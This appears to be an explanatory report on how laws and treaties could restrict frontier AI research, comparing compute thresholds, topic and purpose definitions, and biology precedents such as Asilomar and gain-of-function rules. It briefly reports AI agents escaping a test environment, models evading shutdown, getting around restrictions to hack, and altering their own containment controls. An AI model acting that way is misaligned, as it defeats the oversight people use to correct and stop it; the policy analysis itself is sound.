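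Dean told Patel that Google's researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and then run larger experiments that combine the ones that still work. Shazeer said that improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time. Small trials are still very useful for discarding bad ideas. Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, which would use as much compute as 100 full-sized experiments.

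But some valuable work needs no large experiments. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, describes an experiment that combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At 10^19 operations, which take eight H100s less than an hour, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A small group could make progress on data by filtering text in different ways and testing the results. However, the article cautions that large models may benefit less from careful filtering than small ones. It also argues that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they stopped large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot measure.

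Finding an idea is therefore much harder to detect than proving it at scale. A few people with one server can find an idea and may leave behind only some code and a notebook. Scher calls eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of that size. Proving an idea at frontier scale takes thousands of chips, a building that can power and cool them, and a large budget. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

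A limit on large training runs would thus mainly stop researchers from proving that new methods work at scale. They could keep collecting ideas that look good in small trials, and whoever broke the limit, or was first to train after it ended, would have a stock of them to try. That group would not get all the benefit at once, because many of the ideas would fail at scale or interfere with one another, and it would need several large runs to find out which. Researchers could still prove some methods while the limit was in force, because the draft treaty's compute rules would permit approved runs of up to 10^24 operations, more than any innovation on Barnett's list used in total. The treaty's research rules would therefore have to specify which new methods people could test in those runs.

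### How many people can advance the frontier

If small experiments are too hard to find, a government might watch the people who could run them. Scher and colleagues collected estimates of the number of such people, which range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions depending on the skills required.

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, then head of an Amazon laboratory working on artificial general intelligence. He said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous compute budget to develop a frontier model. The MIRI team estimated the technical staff of the leading companies by counting the contributors named in six announcements and technical reports, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The team raised the total from 2,708 to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish comparable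 lists.

The wider counts are much rougher. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main makers of chips and chipmaking equipment employ about 900,000 people, though only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by Hugging Face's 8 million users and the 4.8 million students of one popular online machine learning course. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate for frontier research.

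These numbers measure different abilities. Luan was describing people who can be trusted to run a huge, expensive project, which is closer to proving ideas at scale than to finding them. A contributor list includes engineers who keep the chips running or prepare data and may never have proposed a new method. It also leaves out academic researchers, who produced seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study, including FlashAttention. A register of company staff would therefore miss some of the people who can find new ideas, though it would cover most of those who can prove them.

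Even so, a government could track a few tens of thousands of people to some extent. Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues that a state would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing their absence. The argument is strongest for a programme that needs many well-known specialists at once, and weaker for two or three graduate students with an unusual idea. It also assumes that humans continue to do the research.

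### When AI systems do the research

By 2026 AI systems were already doing some AI research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved nearly all of it fifteen months later. The company also cites METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

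The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of that code has become the new constraint inside the company. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. The share of code that a model writes is therefore a poor guide to how much faster research goes.

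Outside reviewers have found the evidence weaker than the companies' figures suggest. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so its criticism is not evidence that automation is slow.

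*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly found that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A government that wanted to restrict research once automation passed some level would currently have to ask the companies whether it had passed that level.

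How far automation speeds up discovery also depends on whether researchers' effort can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can make up for a lack of the other. If compute (*K*) and research labour (*L*) each started at 1 and were perfect substitutes, progress would depend on *K* + *L*, and a thousandfold increase in labour would raise that sum from 2 to 1,001. If σ were zero, progress would depend on the smaller of the two, so the extra labour would add nothing.

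*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for frontier AI companies using two models. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in the baseline model, but σ was close to zero in the second, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The study had too little data on research compute and wages to settle which is right. Barnett's findings differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues in the same way. If small experiments are enough, millions of automated researchers could speed up progress using the chips that companies already have, but if progress needs experiments at the frontier, they would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

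Automation would probably speed up finding ideas more than proving them. Dean told Patel that he hoped automated search could work through ideas a hundred times faster, but Shazeer replied that experiments at the largest scale would not speed up. Improving data may be the exception, because much of that work consists of filtering text, training a small model and checking its score. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could simply try many such improvements.

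Controls on people are much less effective under these conditions. A government can interview a few thousand researchers or track where they work, but neither measure restricts the use of a copied model. A company that no longer needs a large staff would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. However, Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people.

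Chips then become the main thing left to watch, because automated researchers need them both to run and to do experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates these two uses and treats a shortage of compute for either as a possible bottleneck. A training threshold covers neither use well, since running a finished model involves no training and most experiments are small. Once a model can produce a dangerous successor, governments would have to watch even clusters of a few GPUs, as Barnett warned. But a cluster that small could not run thousands of copies along with their experiments, so a group hiding from inspectors would still work far more slowly than one with a large data centre.

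## Separating harmful from beneficial research in a legal definition

A government that monitors chips or researchers still has to define which work it forbids. This is hard because most AI research is dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. If a new training method cuts the computing needed to a quarter, a hospital can use it to train a model that reads scans, and a weapons programme can use it to train a model that designs nerve agents. A reviewer cannot tell from the paper which of them will use it.

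Sometimes only a very small change separates harmful from beneficial uses of research. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, described an experiment in which they made their drug-design software reward molecules that looked poisonous instead of penalising them. In under six hours the software produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. More accurate toxicity predictions help such software protect patients, but would also make it more useful to a poisoner.

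Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on human judgements. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, which lets them convey goals that are hard to write as a formula. By 2022 OpenAI had used the technique to make language models follow instructions. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the technique to train ChatGPT.

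Lawmakers can define restricted research by topic, by the size or abilities of the resulting system, or by purpose. The MIRI draft treaty mostly uses topics, while the US bills of 2026 use size and abilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the most successful example from another field, uses purpose.

### Restricting topics: Article VIII of the draft treaty

The draft treaty has two published versions. *Article VIII* of the version that accompanies the book, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, restricts research in five categories. The broadest covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would raise the models' capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Another covers methods for training models across many sites or on consumer hardware. The other three cover better chipmaking, better designs for AI chips, and approaches to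 AI other than machine learning.

Some of this research is on the list because it would make the treaty harder to enforce. Spreading a training run over many sites, for example, lets a developer use clusters too small for inspectors to notice, even though it does not make the model smarter.

The category for approaches other than machine learning is very broad. Read literally, it includes research on software that proves theorems or plans delivery routes, since such software often relies on search and logic rather than learning. But broad wording helps the definition stay current as methods change. According to the treaty's notes, AlphaGo, a leading system of 2016 that played the board game Go, does not fit neatly into today's sequence of pretraining, post-training and use. A list built around the methods of 2016 would have been out of date within a few years.

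Restricted research is either controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to review by the treaty's international agency, the ISIA. They must prevent banned research and may not support it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. In some countries, this would conflict with free-speech law. The article gives no test for sorting research into the two tiers and leaves that to the agency's Research Controls division. A researcher can therefore learn from the text that her topic is restricted, but not whether working on it is a crime.

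The division can also change the categories, subject to the treaty's procedure for changes, and it answers questions from researchers who are unsure how the rules apply to them. Its power to change the categories can keep the list current, but makes the law less predictable. Each country has to enforce the ban in its own territory, so whenever the division changed a definition, national courts would need to determine when the new wording took effect and whether researchers could reasonably have known about it.

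The treaty version published by Scher and colleagues exempts application-specific research, which is AI research for one use, such as medical diagnosis, that is not meant to raise general ability. They say their restrictions narrowly target work that advances towards superintelligence or endangers the agreement, and they acknowledge that the world would forgo some beneficial AI. The exemption would protect much ordinary medical and industrial work. At least on a plain reading, it would also have protected the transformer, because the 2017 paper was mainly about machine translation. Because the exemption depends on what researchers intend, it cannot exclude results they did not foresee.

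### Restricting systems: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Act has a temporary part and a permanent part.

The House bill's temporary pause would apply to advanced AI systems, which the bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not already released.

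This trigger is ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, falls between the two. The pause would also not restrict most research on new methods, since none of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took as many as 10^24 operations. It would mainly stop researchers from trying those methods on the largest models.

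The permanent part bans artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors' own documents define differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. This narrower wording matches The Standard's account of the bill, but whether it covers a given system still depends on how officials count domains. A model might beat people in most domains if officials count written examinations, but not if they count jobs.

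A system also counts as superintelligence if it has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test for that directly, so the Act gives officials a more measurable standard. It would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The Act lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, lists others, including evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

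Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The bill's sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Under what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty, a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets.

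In early December 2026 both bills were still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again in January. President Trump, who opposes such limits, could still veto the bill. Because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, Sanders will have to reintroduce it, which gives the sponsors a chance to change the definitions.

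### Whether today's models would already be illegal

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the Act would outlaw models that companies already use. He cites a press release in which the sponsors stated that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities resemble traits on the list. He accepts that people could argue over what "greatly accelerate" means, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

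The argument over "greatly" matters because there are now figures to which the word could be applied. Schlangen cites a METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly". Congress could set a numerical threshold instead, but officials would then depend on the companies' own data to apply it.

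Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. In US law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A manager who released a coding model after colleagues warned that it could speed up AI research would have reason to fear prosecution, even if she had no interest in building superintelligence.

The sponsors' statements suggest that they would accept part of this criticism and regard it as the purpose of the bill. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would immediately halt dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Sanders said in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that he would rather be accused of alarmism than be "asleep at the wheel". The bill also allows milder remedies than destroying existing models. The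 department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and could order a company to modify a system or disconnect it from the internet.

Developers may be able to remove some traits from a model. For example, they can leave most of the relevant biology out of its training data and still sell a good writing assistant. The ability to speed up AI research is much harder to remove because it consists largely of writing software, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a model without those skills is of little use to ordinary programmers. On this trait, Schlangen seems to be right that the text covers more than a ban on superintelligence would suggest.

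In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes the aim more narrowly, defining superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Most current models would be legal under that definition. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in the summer would be a hard case, because they escaped control for a time but people could still shut them down.

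### Restricting only self-improvement

A narrower law could forbid only recursive self-improvement and leave ordinary models unrestricted. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" on this subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. There is little wording in the existing Act that he could reuse, because it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

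Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, has proposed a similar ban in his Human Control Over AI Act. The bill was still being planned when *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) described it, based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC. It would forbid recursive self-improvement and models that alter their basic goals or their containment and shutdown controls without human involvement. Both prohibitions would apply until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disable safeguards and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in Sanders's bill, so researchers would have less to fear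 from an honest mistake.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has called for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement. The word "fully" limits what the ban would cover. At Anthropic, for example, people still review the code that Claude writes, so the company's present methods would probably remain legal under Bengio's rule, but Sanders's first trait would cover them.

A company can satisfy any rule based on autonomy with very little human involvement. Suppose an AI system proposes and runs 1,000 experiments a day and one employee has to approve each one. In an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. The process isn't fully autonomous, but she can't exercise much judgement. A workable definition would have to specify what the person must understand and be able to stop, which is harder to write than a requirement that somebody be present.

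These bans also don't restrict discoveries that people make themselves. This appeals to anyone worried about harm to science, but human researchers made most of the algorithmic progress that weakens a training threshold.

### Defining by purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemists faced the same problem long before AI researchers did. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and a starting material for mustard gas. A treaty that banned every chemical with a military use would have closed much of the chemical industry.

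The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by their intended use. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. This exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory may hold a few grams of a nerve agent to test an antidote, but it could not justify holding a tonne for the same reason.

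The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, which determine what governments must declare and inspectors may check. The lists do not limit the definition of a weapon. Chlorine, which water companies use to kill bacteria, is on none of them, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army drops it on a town. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the lists either. Governments added its chemical family in 2019, but the attack had already broken the Convention because the attackers used the agent to poison people.

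The same approach could help with some AI research. A law could permit work on training methods for medicine or science as long as the scale was consistent with that purpose, measuring scale by compute instead of quantity. A hospital could use 10^20 operations to improve a scan reader without special explanation, but it would have to explain using 10^25.

AI research differs from chemical weapons in two important ways, though. First, a few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory cannot poison a city, however many people know about them, whereas a training method that a hospital publishes is immediately available to everyone for any purpose. Second, the Convention assumes that the danger lies in someone's intention to kill, but Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that nobody intended to be harmful. A company that trains one to cure cancer has a permitted purpose. A purpose test therefore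 works best against misuse, such as the design of weapons, and does little to prevent the loss of control that motivates the treaty.

### Five research projects under each rule

The table compares the rules by applying the plainest reading of each to particular projects. For Article VIII, "restricted" can mean either controlled or banned, since the text doesn't specify which.

| Project | Article VIII | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Khanna's and Bengio's bans on self-improvement |
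|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model with a new architecture | Restricted if the design would improve frontier models; probably exempt in the report version | Legal unless it helps to design weapons | Legal |
| Model compression that saves energy | Restricted | Illegal during the pause if the model took 10^25 operations or more | Legal |
| Training across hospitals that cannot pool data | Restricted if the method is new; exemption uncertain | Legal | Legal |
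| Interpretability | Restricted only if the result would improve frontier models | Legal to observe any model; illegal during the pause to alter a covered one | Legal |
| Learning from human feedback | Restricted | Illegal during the pause on a covered model | Legal, though Khanna's agency would license frontier training |

How the treaty treats research on a protein model depends on whether a reviewer looks at the model's architecture or its application. The topic test in Article VIII applies to the architecture, which may also work on sequences of words, while the exemption depends on the application, which is medical. The treaty's separate limits on compute could also matter, because the largest version of ESM3, a protein model from the US company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 operations to train, right at the level where the treaty would ban training. That is far below the trigger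 in the Act, but the Act's trait on weapons could cover a protein model of any size, because a model that can design useful proteins may be able to design toxic ones.

Compression makes a finished model smaller, often by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. At 4 bits they take up 35 gigabytes and fit. This reduces the chips and electricity needed both by ordinary operators and by anyone who wants to run a dangerous model in secret. Compression is one of the clearer cases because Article VIII explicitly mentions the efficiency of AI use. The Act is less clear about small models made by distillation. If officials count only the operations used to train the small model itself, it may fall well below 10^25 even though most of its ability came from a model above that level.

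The hospital project is probably the worst fit for Article VIII. Privacy law often prevents hospitals from pooling patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central computer, which combines them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 20 institutions used this method to build a model that predicted how much oxygen patients would need. Federated learning is a form of distributed training, and Article VIII restricts research on distributed training whatever its purpose. Applying a known method to a new disease might still be allowed, since the article covers research into methods. But research into a better way of combining the hospitals' adjustments would fall under the article, because a developer could use the result to hide a large training run. The exemption for application-specific research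 might cover this work, but only if reviewers looked at the disease and ignored the method.

Interpretability is the study of how a network produces its output, and many safety researchers hope it will help them detect deception. Its results are hard to classify in advance. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms in a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. Later that year a team at Stanford used tests based on this finding to design a network that could process long texts more efficiently. Article VIII would probably have allowed the first project and restricted the second, although the second depended on the first.

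The Act causes a different problem for interpretability research. Researchers often test an explanation by changing part of a model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as they expect. Academics can do this with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, because it is free to download. During the pause, altering the model this way might be illegal, even though the Act is meant to make AI safer.

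Article VIII restricts learning from human feedback because it clearly improves the models. This training may also be what stops a model from helping someone build a bomb, so a regulator would have good reason to permit it under control. The bans on self-improvement do not cover it as long as people give the feedback, but many developers now let a model judge the answers, following principles that people have written. That is still not fully autonomous, but a model that trains on its own judgements is improving itself in an ordinary sense. Khanna's text would need to specify whether this counts as self-improvement.

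The bans on self-improvement cover none of the five projects in their usual form, while Article VIII could cover all of them. Neither result is a drafting mistake. Article VIII is meant to slow the discovery of better methods, and these projects produce such methods.

### How many harmless papers a good reviewer would stop

Even with a clear definition, reviewers will make mistakes, and because harmful research is rare, most of the papers they stop may be harmless. Suppose that 10,000 papers come up for review, less than half the number submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Of these, 100 are harmful. A reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

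harmful papers found = 0.90 × 100 = 90

harmful papers missed = 100 − 90 = 10

harmless papers stopped = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The reviewer stops 585 papers, of which only 90, or about 15%, are harmful. Harmless papers outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a reviewer with these seemingly low error rates stops many harmless papers by mistake. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

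| Harmful papers in 10,000 | Harmless papers wrongly flagged | Harmful found | Harmful missed | Harmless stopped | Harmful share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

A second reviewer would help. If she checked the 585 flagged papers with the same accuracy and independently of the first, she would flag 81 of the harmful ones and only about 25 of the harmless ones. But 19 harmful papers would get through instead of 10. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because reviewers with the same training tend to misjudge the same papers.

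All this assumes that the definition is right and only the reviewer errs. A broad definition can also cover harmless papers. If a rule against more efficient methods covered 3,000 of the 10,000 papers, including 95 of the harmful ones, a reviewer who applied it perfectly would stop 2,905 harmless papers. Better reviewers could not correct this, because the law would require them to stop those papers.

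Whether 495 harmless papers are too many depends on how much harm a missed paper could do. In the first example, the reviewer stops 5.5 harmless papers for each harmful one, so the review is worthwhile if preventing one harmful paper matters more than losing 5.5 harmless ones. People who think a single discovery could lead to human extinction will accept that ratio, and probably a far worse one, but they should also worry most about the ten harmful papers the reviewer missed. People who expect harm on the scale of a serious computer crime may not, especially if the harmless papers include medical research. The balance also changes if a wrong flag delays a project by a few weeks instead of ending it.

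## Restricting part of a field: pauses, review tiers and their costs

Reviewers will inevitably stop some harmless work, but a government can limit the damage by restricting only part of a field. Biologists and their funders have tried three ways to do this. A moratorium temporarily halts named experiments. Tiered review lets experiments go ahead under precautions that increase with the risk. Funding conditions leave the work legal but withhold public money from some of it. Researchers have measured the harm that two of these restrictions did to surrounding research.

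### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their species did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter advised only caution in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, and it proposed no limits on the rest of molecular biology.

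The signatories could not enforce any of this. But the US National Academy of Sciences backed them, few laboratories had the technique, and some of the signatories ran those laboratories. Western researchers generally complied, although Soviet scientists did not.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the EK2 level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the spliced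 DNA outside the laboratory.

Physical and biological containment reduce risk together. If one bacterium in a million escaped from the room and one in 100 million of those survived, only one in 10^14 would do both. Researchers could therefore make up for weaker containment of one kind with stronger containment of the other. To splice random fragments of primate DNA, they could use either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with a strain that had passed further tests. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments outright, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin.

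The rules formally applied only to NIH-funded work, though most companies said they would follow them. Years of experiments produced no known outbreak, so the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most gene splicing needed no special precautions. Asilomar shows that a pause can end with workable rules and do little lasting harm to a field. It is weaker evidence that such rules can contain a serious danger, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than feared.

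### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They continued to test viruses found in nature. The group ended the pause after a year, but said that researchers with US funding should wait until the US government had set its conditions.

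In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government began its own pause by withholding new money from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. Such experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Officials also asked researchers who already had grants for this work to stop voluntarily. Tests on natural strains could continue unless they were likely to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible.

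The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later released 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, after looking at the projects individually. An exception can be sensible for MERS research because the virus doesn't infect ordinary mice. A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine in mice may first have to adapt the virus to them, which makes it more harmful to a mammal.

In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause. Before the NIH could fund work expected to enhance a potential pandemic virus, a committee of the Department of Health and Human Services had to weigh the risks and benefits. By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects, and critics suspected that the NIH was referring too few.

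Universities had already prepared for a broader policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and directing agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research immediately. In September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The new policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

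The new policy forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of several listed outcomes (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*). The seven outcomes include making an organism more transmissible, undermining vaccines, conferring resistance to treatment and recreating an extinct organism (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Projects that might meet the definition can still get funding after their institution, the government and an independent body have reviewed them. Institutions must check all their life sciences research against the criteria, and violators can lose access to federal grants for up to five years.

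Earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, while this one applies to any organism. A list is easy to follow, but Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, thinks no list could cover everything biologists might do. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he therefore welcomes the individual review of unclear cases. The disadvantage is that researchers have to predict an experiment's outcome to know whether the rule applies.

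虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. It also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. According to the report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis researchers often breed drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, which could still narrow the definition.

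### The cost of the select-agent rules

The US government regulates certain germs and toxins, called select agents, because someone could use them as weapons. They include anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 restricted who could work with select agents and required detailed records and tighter security. The rules also require advance approval for "restricted experiments". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that the regulations named only two categories of these. They concern drug resistance and potent toxins, much like the first kind of experiment in the 1974 letter.

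Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for damage to research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and collaborations before and after 2002 and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. Contrary to what many people expected, both fields produced more papers and involved more organisations, and the work did not become concentrated in a few large institutions.

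The number of papers per dollar fell. The next table combines anthrax and Ebola figures from Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* with a calculation of the cost per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

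The figures for *Klebsiella* stayed the same, according to Discover's *Study*.

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Some scientists said that paperwork had doubled the time their projects took. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. A virologist at a US Army laboratory said that clearance to enter its most secure area had taken her about a month in 1998, but that newcomers now waited six to nine months just to enter the less secure laboratory where they trained for it.

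The rules also did some harm to work they barely covered. Collaboration between US and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Author turnover also rose in select-agent research, but not in the control field.

The rules probably don't explain the whole rise in cost. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government spent far more on biodefence, and a sudden increase in funding usually pays for new buildings and inexperienced teams before it produces papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the two effects, because it was neither under the rules nor a biodefence priority. Paper counts also don't measure quality or any attacks the rules prevented. Still, the delays and security costs that scientists described are direct effects of the rules, so the rules seem to have caused at least part of the rise.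 *Pathogen Security* cites Casadevall and Relman, who suggested that the rules could leave society more vulnerable by slowing work on treatments and vaccines.

### The effect of limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only to study existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that a laboratory keeps growing. They could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

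Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by tracking later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell articles. They compared citations by US scientists with citations by scientists elsewhere. To allow for the general spread of science to other countries, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that researchers discovered at about the same time and that Bush's policy did not affect. In simplified form, the calculation is

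effect = (US growth / foreign growth in stem-cell citations) ÷ (US growth / foreign growth in RNA interference citations)

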